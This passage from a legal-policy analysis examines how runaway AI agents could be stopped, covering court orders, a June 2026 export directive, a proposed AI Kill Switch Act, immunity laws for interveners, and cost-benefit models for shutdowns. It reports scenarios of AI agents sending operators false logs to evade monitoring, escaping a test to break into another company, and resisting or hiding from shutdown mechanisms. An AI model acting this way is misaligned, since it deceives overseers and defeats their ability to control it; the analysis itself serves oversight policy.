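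A company could save time by preparing draft pleadings, draft sworn statements and a list of contacts at the main hosts, but it could not prepare the evidence about a particular agent in advance. A court is therefore more likely to help against an agent that causes harm over days or weeks than against one that causes harm faster.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues published on 28 October 2026, describes a case of this kind. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't stop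 the agent because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the servers.

The paper ranks six responses: monitoring the agent, voluntarily disconnecting from the network, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, forcing network companies to cut off the data centre, and disconnecting the data centre from the electricity grid. Each can fail. For example, if network companies missed one route out of the data centre, the agent would stay connected.

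Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Even if they could, backup generators or batteries might keep the agent running, as on-site power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Officials would also first have to find the right building, which is harder because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be in many more places.

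The paper acknowledges that an agent will probably survive a power cut if it can move to new servers faster than people can find it and get an order. A court order against one data centre would have the same weakness. But in the paper's example, the agent has been at work for weeks and its location is known once someone traces it. A court that could act within three days would still be useful there, particularly if the data centre's owner wanted to help but feared that its tenant would sue.

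The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) is an older precedent for an order aimed at a host. The Federal Trade Commission obtained it in June 2009, without notice, against Pricewert, which ran the internet host 3FN. The agency accused the host itself of knowingly sheltering criminals. A data centre hosting a runaway AI agent would usually be a bystander, so a court would have less reason to shut down the whole facility.

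### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Officials can move faster if they do not need a judge. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone.

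The department has not published the letter. In Just Security's view, its most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The company must then stop the activity or get a licence. The department earlier sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia over exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

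The reason for the order is disputed. Another company had reported that it could bypass Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other available models behaved the same way. At least one security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

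The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, after 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks a standard way to evaluate such risks and choose a proportionate remedy. The June episode supports that criticism, because officials worried about a weakness in a model's safeguards used a power over exports, which led to a worldwide shutdown that also cut off Americans.

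An export-control letter binds the company that receives it. The department could presumably write to a cloud host that supplies a model to foreigners, but the June letter went to Anthropic. The power is also not well suited to stopping one dangerous agent, because it controls who may receive a technology. For example, it would do little to stop an American company's agent from attacking an American hospital.

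The 2018 Act does not appear to protect a company from lawsuits for obeying such a letter. Contract law usually excuses a supplier from doing something the government has made illegal, which would help Anthropic if a foreign customer sued. An American customer could argue that the letter did not prohibit serving Americans. Anthropic would answer that it had no practical way to obey without stopping service to everyone, and a court might well agree. However, an older emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars liability for good-faith actions taken in reliance on it.

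### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a power specifically for AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and it was still a proposal in September, when Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) described it.

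Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft dated 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these would count as a covered incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
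- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last two do not require injury or damage, so the Secretary could act early. But the incident must already have occurred, so a credible warning that an agent was about to escape would not be enough for an order.

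The Secretary could order the company to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The action must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

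The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Like a restraining order, the order would take effect before the company could argue against it, but no judge would see the evidence beforehand and the order would not expire after 14 days.

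The draft excludes from covered incidents anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, because its agents were taking a structured test when they escaped. The better reading is that the exclusion would not apply, since breaking into another company was no part of the test and the draft defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the wording still gives a company room to argue when officials want it to act at once.

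The bill would not cover most hosts. It applies to companies that operate an AI system costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large cloud provider that sells access to frontier models might qualify. A company like Modal that only rents out the server probably would not, nor would the mid-sized firm in the Brown example. The Secretary could revise the definitions by rule.

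The draft has no clause protecting a company that obeys an order. A hospital that relied on the model and lost it without warning could still sue, and the company would have to argue that federal law left it no alternative. That defence is probably good if the company did exactly what the order required, but weaker if it shut down more than necessary because that was quicker. The draft also does not protect a host or researcher who acts before the Secretary does.

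In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) criticise proposals for kill switches for leaving unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when. H.R. 9917 identifies the official and lists the possible actions, so this criticism applies to it most strongly on timing. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The bill partly addresses this by requiring large companies to maintain a way to shut down their own systems, but it provides no way to shut down a copy of the model running somewhere the company does not control.

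### Britain and South Korea

British proposals come closer to covering hosts. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate larger data centres and let ministers give directions to regulated companies on national-security grounds. An amendment would add a more explicit power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Ministers could use either power against an agent whose operator nobody had identified, because they would only need to know which data centre it was in.

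One data centre may hold the servers of thousands of customers, so ministers would need a way to order its operator to disconnect only one tenant. An operator that followed a lawful direction would have a strong defence against a customer's contract claim, because it had a legal duty to act. An express immunity would still reassure the operator more, especially if the direction left it to work out which servers to switch off.

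South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. As first enacted, it allows the science ministry to order an AI business that has violated the Act to stop or correct the violation, and to fine a business that disobeys up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Because the ministry can issue an order only after a violation, it could lack grounds to act against a dangerous agent. The Act applies to businesses that develop AI or use it in their products and services, which would not obviously include a data centre that only rents out space. It does not expressly protect a business that obeys an order and then faces a claim from its customers.

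## Good Samaritan laws and other statutory immunities

A host or researcher who acts before a judge or official orders it needs some other legal protection. Legislatures have often provided such protection for other kinds of emergency. The best-known example is the Good Samaritan law, which shields bystanders from liability when they give first aid to strangers. California passed the first one in 1959, and every state now has one.

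### The parts of a Good Samaritan law

California's current law protects anyone who gives emergency help at the scene in good faith and without pay. The person they helped cannot recover damages unless the helper was grossly negligent or knowingly ignored an obvious danger. Most states have similar conditions, some of which suit an AI emergency badly.

An AI agent that is encrypting a hospital's records has clearly caused an emergency, but the "scene" is harder to identify because the cloud host may be a thousand miles from the hospital. A legislature would have to define the emergency by the harm under way rather than the helper's location.

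Courts can also read "help" narrowly. In 2004 Lisa Torti pulled a colleague, Alexandra Van Horn, out of a crashed car because she thought it might explode. Van Horn, who was left paralysed, claimed that the rescue had made her injuries worse. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held 4–3 that the state's Good Samaritan law covered only medical care, so the suit could go ahead. The legislature extended the law to non-medical help the next year. A court could similarly decide that switching off a server is not the kind of help a Good Samaritan law protects.

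The good-faith requirement and the gross-negligence exception are easier to apply to AI emergencies. Together they protect someone who acted honestly but a little carelessly. They might protect a hosting company that misread one digit of an IP address and suspended the wrong account, but probably not one that suspended the account without checking its own records.

Good Samaritan laws' conditions on payment and prior duty are poorly suited to private emergency action against dangerous AI systems. *Good Samaritan Laws*, a legal guide for clinicians, explains that these statutes generally exclude rescuers who already had a duty to act, because people who must help anyway don't need immunity to persuade them. In *Clayton v. Kelly*, the Georgia Court of Appeals said that protecting such people would leave public policy "ill served". Legislatures usually exclude them by requiring that the help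 be free.

A host usually has no duty to help the hospital, so immunity might influence its decision. But the customer it cuts off is paying it, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as payment for the rescue. A security firm hired by the hospital would clearly fail the requirement that rescuers be unpaid, even if it were the most competent party available. A volunteer researcher would easily meet the requirement, although an outsider often knows least about what else the server does.

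The biggest difference between first aid and an emergency AI shutdown is who bears the loss. A bystander who cracks a man's rib while restarting his heart injures the same person he is rescuing. If a hosting provider shuts down the wrong server to protect a hospital, the loss falls on a customer who gained nothing from the rescue. The doctrine of private necessity usually requires the rescuer to compensate the customer in that situation, and an immunity copied from first-aid law would take that compensation away.

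A state law of this kind also could not stop a prosecution or civil suit under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so Congress would have to create any immunity for people who enter someone else's computer.

### Immunities from medicine, banking and copyright

Legislatures have protected other people who act under pressure, on quite different terms. Maritime law goes further and pays them.

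| Rule | What the protected party gets | What it must do | Who bears the cost of an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREP Act | Immunity from nearly all claims | Stay within a government declaration | The injured person, with some help from a federal fund |
| SAFETY Act | A cap on liability, and sometimes a near-complete defence | Get approval in advance | Insurers up to the cap, then the injured person |
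| Bank reporting | Immunity for the report | Report suspicions and keep the report secret | The customer |
| Copyright takedown | Immunity for removing material | Tell the customer and, if the customer objects, usually restore it | The customer |
| Maritime salvage | A reward | Volunteer and succeed | The owner, unless the salvor was careless |

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, protects those who make, distribute or administer vaccines, drugs and devices in a public health emergency. Once the health secretary issues a declaration naming the threat and the products, anyone it covers is immune from claims for losses connected with those products, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Congress also set up a fund to cover medical bills, lost earnings and death benefits. Claimants have one year to apply, and the fund has compensated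 very few of those who applied over COVID-19 products.

A better-run fund would compensate a clinic whose appointment system went down because a host stopped the wrong agent, without the clinic having to prove negligence or the host having to pay. Waiting for a declaration could take too long, but the health secretary can also issue one before a threat arrives. Officials could likewise issue one in advance for a defined AI emergency, such as agents copying themselves from one cloud to another.

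Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security reviews anti-terrorism products and services before anyone needs them. If the department approves one, the seller's liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry. A higher level of approval gives the seller a presumed defence against claims, which a plaintiff can overcome only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the department.

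A firm with an automatic tool for stopping AI agents could go through a similar review. Officials could require the kind of test that Delta says CrowdStrike never ran on its update. The review would not help a researcher who has to improvise.

The SAFETY Act also applies only if the department later decides that an act of terrorism took place. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, sued more than 1,000 victims to establish that the Act barred their claims. MGM argued that the Act applied because the concert's security firm had approval under it, but the department had not decided that the shooting was an act of terrorism. MGM later settled for up to $800 million, so the courts never ruled on whether the Act applied. An intervener with this kind of protection might have to act without knowing whether it applied.

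American banks must report transactions that they suspect involve a crime, and may not tell the customer. In return, nobody can sue a bank, under any law or contract, for filing a report. The statute has no explicit good-faith requirement, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether to impose one. Financial institutions file more than four million of these reports a year, partly because a bank can be penalized for missing a suspicious transaction but risks almost nothing by reporting an innocent one.

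That immunity covers the report but not a decision to freeze the customer's money. British law, by contrast, generally requires a bank that suspects a transfer involves criminal property to hold it and ask the National Crime Agency for consent. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank can proceed.

HSBC reported suspected money laundering and delayed four transfers for a customer named Jayesh Shah in 2006 and 2007. Shah claimed that the delays had cost him more than $300 million because the authorities in Zimbabwe learned of the bank's suspicion and seized his assets. HSBC won in 2012 after showing that its staff's suspicion was genuine. In 2015, Parliament added an express civil immunity for good-faith reports. A host could similarly pause an account, report it to an agency, and restart it after a fixed time unless the agency objected. The period would have to be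 much shorter than the seven working days used for banks, which would be ruinous for an online shop.

Under American copyright law, a host that removes material in good faith after someone else complains is immune from suits over the removal, even if the material turns out to be lawful. Section 230(c)(2) also depends on good faith, but the copyright rules add further steps. The host must promptly tell the customer about the removal. If the customer sends a formal objection, the host must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court.

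A complainant who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation is liable for the resulting damage. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, paid $125,000 after a federal judge found in 2004 that it had done this to suppress leaked emails about problems with its machines. But in *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a case about a home video of a toddler dancing, the Ninth Circuit held that complainants who honestly believe their claim are not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after Stephanie Lenz posted the video.

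This division would suit the hospital and its host. The hospital knows whether someone is attacking it, and the host knows which account is responsible. The host could rely on the hospital's report, and the hospital would pay if it had lied. But if the hospital had honestly mistaken a security test for an attack, the customer could not recover damages from either. The duty to restore would also need an exception for an agent that was still dangerous.

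### Salvage and the economics of rescue

A person who voluntarily saves a ship or its cargo from danger at sea can claim a reward from the owner, even if they didn't agree on a price beforehand. A court or arbitrator sets the amount, based mainly on the value saved, the danger and the rescuer's skill. The reward cannot exceed the value saved, and a rescuer who saves nothing normally gets nothing. The ship's captain can refuse help if the refusal is reasonable.

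Salvage rules once gave salvors little reason to prevent pollution. A salvor who towed a leaking tanker away from the coast and then lost it had saved the beaches but no property. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage therefore makes the shipowner cover the expenses of protecting the environment, sometimes with a bonus, even if the ship sinks. By analogy, the operator of a runaway AI agent would pay the host that stopped it, even if the benefit went to a third party such as a hospital.

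Landes and Posner, in *Altruism in Law and Economics*, explain why the law pays some rescuers and not others. Most rescues demand little of the rescuer, and altruism is enough to motivate them. It is less likely to be enough when a rescue demands more, so the law lets salvors at sea and professionals such as doctors on land claim payment where the burden would otherwise discourage them.

In a simplified version of this account, someone intervenes if

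a × B > C + p × L

Here B is the harm the rescue prevents, and a is the fraction of that harm the rescuer treats as its own. C is the cost of acting, p is the chance of losing a lawsuit, and L is the cost of losing it. An immunity removes the last term, p × L.

Suppose a host could save a hospital $5 million by suspending a customer. Because it cares about its reputation and the patients, the host values that saving at 1 per cent, or $50,000. Staff time and lost business would cost it $20,000, and a 10 per cent chance of losing a $400,000 lawsuit adds an expected $40,000. The total of $60,000 exceeds $50,000, so the host does nothing. With immunity from the lawsuit, it would act. But if the customer paid the host $1 million a year and would leave over the suspension, immunity would make no difference. The host would then act only if it were rewarded or legally required to.

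Liability therefore holds interveners back only where the expected cost of a lawsuit is large enough to change their decision. Nobody has measured this for hosts, and the evidence comes from other kinds of rescue.

### Rescue Without Law

Law professor David Hyman spent more than four years counting American rescues and failures to rescue for *Rescue Without Law*, published in the *Texas Law Review* in 2006. According to the University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*, he took failures from news reports and other sources, and rescues from the records of the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards for rescues.

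Hyman found an average of 1.7 failures to rescue a year, compared with 263 rescues in which people risked their own safety and 1,003 in which they did not, or about 740 rescues for every failure. Roughly 100 people a year died trying to save someone, six times as many as had died from failures to rescue in the previous ten years combined.

Hyman's ratio of rescues to failures to rescue is probably far too favourable. Organisations look for rescuers to honour, but people who walk past an emergency seldom report it. The failures he counts are the notorious ones, so his figures don't measure how often people quietly do nothing. Perez cites better evidence for the same optimistic view, a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

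Hyman was also testing a different legal rule, the duty to rescue. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, he explains that the debate over whether the law should require rescue had assumed that people often fail to help. Only three states had a general duty when he published. His results suggest that people often help without one, but they do not show how many would stop helping if they lost their immunity.

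The deaths are relevant to AI because they show that some people intervene too readily. Hyman wanted rescuers to get better training. Opponents of a duty to rescue also argue that the duty would keep capable people away from beaches and other places where someone might need them. A host with a duty to stop every dangerous agent it noticed might similarly monitor less.

### Bystanders and resuscitation

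People often say they fear being sued for attempting cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In a Chinese survey, *Public Knowledge and Attitudes towards Bystander Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in China*, 98.7 per cent of respondents would perform CPR on a relative and 76.3 per cent on a stranger. Asked why they would hesitate to help a stranger, 53.2 per cent mentioned legal problems and 44.4 per cent a lack of knowledge. A systematic review, *Influencing factors of public willingness to implement cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, found similar legal worries in Britain and Italy. The researchers in every study it covered wrote their own questionnaires, so the results are hard to compare. The answers also record what people expect to do, which may differ from what they would do in an emergency.

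The fear of being sued for helping seems exaggerated, at least in the United States. A University of Florida team reviewed 30 years of lawsuits involving CPR and found only a few against people who had performed it and many more over failures to attempt it, according to CBS News' *Bystander CPR Is Not Legally Risky, Analysis Finds*. The lead author called the public's worry "essentially unfounded" in Medical Xpress' *Legal risk of not performing CPR higher than providing lifesaving assistance* (2019). Good Samaritan laws may be one reason so few people sue rescuers, so these figures do not show that the laws are unnecessary.

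*Survival After Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Before and After Legislation for Bystander CPR* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) examined 13,751 witnessed cardiac arrests in Shenzhen, China, between 2010 and 2022. The city passed an emergency aid law in 2018. Bystanders performed CPR on 4.1 per cent of patients before the law and 18.7 per cent afterwards. The share of patients who survived to leave hospital rose from 0.56 to 2.8 per cent.

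Immunity probably explains only part of that increase. The law clarified bystanders' legal position, but it also covered training and defibrillator placement, and about 200,000 people had received training by the end of 2022. Shenzhen had already given rescuers some legal protection in 2013. CPR by relatives rose from 134 cases to 371, though few people worry that a relative will sue them. CPR by staff at places like shops and stations rose from 13 cases to 178. CPR by passers-by, the group most likely to fear a stranger's lawsuit, rose from 13 cases to 86, but recorded cardiac arrests in public places also rose, from 82 to 374.

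Doctors may respond to immunity more than the public does. A North Carolina survey, reported in UNC School of Medicine's *Is There a Doctor in the House?*, found that doctors who knew more about Good Samaritan laws were more likely to have intervened in an emergency. Knowing about the protection may have encouraged them, or doctors who had helped someone may have looked up the law afterwards.

### Drug overdoses

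Overdose Good Samaritan laws give people who call for help protection from some drug charges, such as possession. They cover the caller's own offence, not liability for a botched rescue. The nearest AI equivalent to the caller would be a researcher who discovered a dangerous agent while trespassing on a server and was afraid to report it.

Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reviewed 17 studies and found a pattern of lower opioid death rates in states with these laws, but warned that the studies were few and had limitations. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018*, by contrast, associated the laws with about 404 more overdose deaths per 300 million people (95 per cent confidence interval 173 to 635). This association does not show that the laws caused the deaths. States may have passed them because deaths were already rising, and more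 dangerous drugs were spreading at the same time. The Public Health Communication Centre (2026), writing about a similar bill in New Zealand, judged the international evidence mixed but positive overall.

Death rates depend on many things besides 911 calls, so studies of the calls are more useful here. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* examined overdose reports from a Pittsburgh programme that gives out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Someone had called 911 in only 16 per cent of the reports. Calls rose briefly after Pennsylvania's law took effect in January 2015, then dropped to under 6 per cent in the last six months of the study.

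For *Naloxone Use, 911 Calls, and Emergency Visits After Nonfatal Overdose*, Saloner, Fredericks and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,097 people who used drugs, recruited through 45 service organisations in four states. Of these, 538 had overdosed in the past year, and someone had called 911 in 61 per cent of their most recent overdoses. Of 213 respondents who explained why nobody called, 61 had regained consciousness without naloxone, 57 had recovered after a bystander gave it, and 46 (21.6 per cent) mentioned fear of the police. The survey could reach only survivors, so it may underestimate how often fear stopped a call that would have saved a life.

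Some of that fear may be realistic. A national survey of police agencies, *National survey findings on law enforcement agency drug response practices* (2023), found that laws protecting overdose victims from arrest made no difference to whether police cited or jailed them. The protection can also be complicated. According to *It's a last straw situation*, a study of rural Ohio, people there can use the immunity only twice, may have to get a referral for addiction treatment within 30 days, and cannot use it while on probation or parole. The study also reports that people who understand these laws correctly are more likely to call for help, but that a law may not be enough by itself. Someone with an unconscious friend is unlikely to work through Ohio's conditions, and an engineer facing an attack at 3 a.m. might do no better with a complicated liability shield.

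### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside him. Two tugged at him briefly, then walked away. No one called for help for about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

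The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes a transit authority statement emphasising that anyone may press the escalator's stop button in an emergency. It is hard to imagine anyone suing a rider for pressing it to free a trapped man, so fear of liability is a poor explanation for why the riders who pulled at him did not press it. They were evidently willing to help, but may not have noticed the button or thought of using it.

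The authority then ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons. The law had not changed when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, but someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed the button and that the rider had a hand injury. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, and the second rider was lucky that someone was so close.

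Professionals can also fail to stop when they should. Perez cites an aviation study which found that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although they have the training and authority to do so and the rules require it every time.

### Whether lawsuits are what holds interveners back

This evidence does not support the claim that fear of lawsuits is the main reason people fail to intervene. Even in the overdose survey, where people risked arrest, most gave other reasons for not calling. Shenzhen got more people to help, but it also trained them and made defibrillators easier to get to.

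Still, immunity could matter more to a cloud host than to a passer-by. A company's lawyers will know about an immunity, whereas the public often does not. The company also has more to lose, and its customers are more likely to sue over lost sales than a person is to sue a stranger who resuscitated them. The North Carolina doctors are probably the closest comparison, since they also have professional assets to protect, and their survey is the one that most suggests immunity has an effect.

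An immunity would probably change the outcome in a fairly narrow set of cases, where a host has recognised the danger, knows which account to stop, and hesitates because the customer might sue for a large sum. It would probably not have ended the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face any sooner, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI seems to have delayed for fear of a lawsuit.

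## Wrongful stops, abuse and the cost of delay

A liability shield is meant to get people to stop dangerous systems that they would otherwise leave running. It will also lead some people to stop harmless ones. Whether the shield is worth having depends on how often harmful systems keep running, how much harm a delay allows, and how often people stop the wrong system or have bad motives for stopping the right one.

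### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez worked from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and dropped another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent.

Withdrawing a system counted as a stop only if it interrupted the system's operation before the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, which was too late to count. Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay the same year counted because the company took Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts.

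| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 | 13% |

The 34 stops by platforms and cloud providers are the closest match to emergency action by a host. Such companies do intervene under existing law, but they did so in fewer than 3 per cent of all the incidents.

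The true share of harmful systems that nobody stops is probably lower than 80 per cent. The database records things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include cases where a host quietly suspends an agent before it does any damage. Visible harms such as deepfakes are also more likely to be reported than failures inside a company.

### How two language models sorted the incidents

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the 1,400 incidents that remained after the first 80. Each used the same reports, without access to the other's answers, to code whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible.

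The models agreed on 91 per cent of incidents for the first question, 80 per cent for the second and 60 per cent for the third. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two models that both usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. It tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates, but 0.32 is still low, and the study's main legal finding depends on that third question.

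Perez settled disagreements under a procedure he had fixed beforehand, deciding many of the hard cases himself. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five of them, which shows that two models can make the same mistake. The error rate across the whole collection is probably lower, because he had picked difficult cases to check.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology was missing in 126.

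The pattern reverses for AI agents. Among the 35 agentic systems in this group, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in five. But 15 of the 30 were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which is too few to support a firm conclusion about software agents.

The figure of 506 also depends heavily on one coding rule. The models had to record a gap as legal if the harm came from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as a deepfake, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the main thing missing was a reliable way to detect deepfakes would call many of those gaps technical. Reclassifying all 331, which is an extreme assumption, would cut the legal share from 80 per cent to 28 per cent.

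### Missing authority and fear of being sued

The 506 cases do not necessarily support a liability shield, because people may have failed to act for lack of authority, not because they feared being sued. American courts used a program called COMPAS for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend, despite evidence that its scores were inaccurate and racially skewed. The courts that heard challenges let its use continue, and nobody else halted it. Immunity from lawsuits would not have given an outsider the power to make the courts stop using it.

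Fear of liability is more likely to explain some of the 340 cases in which someone had the means to stop the system and did not use them, though some operators may have preferred to keep their own product running.

A researcher who knows how to shut down an agent but may not lawfully enter its server both lacks authority to act and has good reason to fear a lawsuit. A statute that permitted the entry would solve both problems, but a cap on damages alone would leave the entry illegal.

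### How sure an intervener should be

An intervener rarely knows for certain that a system is dangerous. A simple rule gives a rough idea of how sure it needs to be. Let p be the chance that the system is dangerous and H the harm that stopping it would prevent. C is the harm of stopping a system that turns out to be innocent, such as a shop's lost sales. K is the collateral harm that any stop causes, even a justified one, including disruption to others who use the same server and the intervener's own staff time. (The letters p and C meant something else in the earlier formula for rescuers.)

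Stopping the system is worthwhile if

p × H > K + (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold, the chance of danger above which a stop does more good than harm:

p* = (K + C) / (H + C)

The numbers in the worked examples here are illustrative. Suppose that stopping a dangerous agent would prevent $50 million of harm to a hospital, stopping an innocent one would cost $2 million, and any stop would cause $1 million of collateral harm. The threshold for stopping an agent is then a 3/52, or about 6 per cent, probability that it is dangerous. An intervener who acted at that threshold would be wrong about 16 times in 17 but would still be right to act.

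The result depends heavily on H, the harm the stop prevents, which may be less than the total harm the system threatens. If copies of the agent on other servers would do half the damage anyway, H falls to $25 million and the threshold rises to 11 per cent. If the intervener believes $5 billion is at stake, the threshold drops to 0.06 per cent. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can use this rule to justify stopping almost anything, so the estimate of H needs evidence as much as the estimate of p does.

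C is easy to underestimate because the losses can outlast the stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order because officials had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government then issued a second order with the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

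Regulators sometimes act well before they are certain. In March 2019 aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. China acted on 11 March, European regulators on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. All were responding to the same crashes, which suggests that even experts set different thresholds for acting.

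### What a 48-hour wait costs

An intervener could ask a court to decide first. Microsoft has obtained restraining orders in anything from a day to three days after filing, so 48 hours is a plausible wait. Suppose for simplicity that the judge always reaches the right answer. Waiting then spares innocent systems, but it lets a dangerous one do two more days of harm. Call that harm D. Acting at once is better than waiting if

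p × D > (1 − p) × (K + C)

Whether it is better depends mostly on how quickly the harm builds up. The table uses the same illustrative figures and assumes a 30 per cent chance that the agent is dangerous. In both columns, a dangerous agent would eventually do $50 million of harm.

| | $1 million of harm an hour | $1 million of harm a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done during the 48 hours | $48 million | $2 million |
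| Expected net benefit of stopping now | $12.6 million | $12.6 million |
| Expected net benefit of waiting for the court | $0.3 million | $14.1 million |
| Chance of danger that justifies not waiting | About 6% | 60% |

Waiting two days loses almost all the benefit of stopping the fast agent. With the slow agent, waiting is worth $1.5 million more than acting immediately, because the judge would prevent most mistakes at little cost. An agent that encrypts a hospital's records overnight is an example of the fast kind, and one that extracts small fraudulent payments over several weeks is an example of the slow kind.

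Judges make mistakes, particularly when they hear only one side, as the judge in the No-IP case did. Waiting is therefore less attractive than it appears in the table.

A host can also pause the agent while the court considers the case. Suppose a 48-hour pause of a harmless agent costs $300,000 in total, compared with $3 million for a full stop. Pausing the slow agent is then worthwhile at a 13 per cent chance of danger, compared with 60 per cent for stopping it outright.

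### Full liability and full immunity

As in the earlier formula for rescuers, an intervener cares most about its own losses and the damages it might have to pay.

Under full liability, the intervener pays for all the harm the stop causes, even if the stop was justified, much as the shipowner did in *Vincent*. Under full immunity, it pays only for its own staff time, $50,000 in this example. The next table shows how likely the danger must be before three kinds of intervener would act out of self-interest. The socially desirable threshold is still about 6 per cent.

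| Intervener | Share of the prevented harm that it would have suffered | Acts under full liability if the chance of danger exceeds | Acts under full immunity if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 100% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Host | 10% | 43% | 1% |
| Outsider | 1% | Never acts | 10% |

Full liability works well for a victim, who gains the whole benefit of the stop and pays its whole cost. It makes the host far too cautious. The host would leave an agent running even with a 40 per cent chance that it was about to do $50 million of damage. The outsider would do nothing even if the danger were certain.

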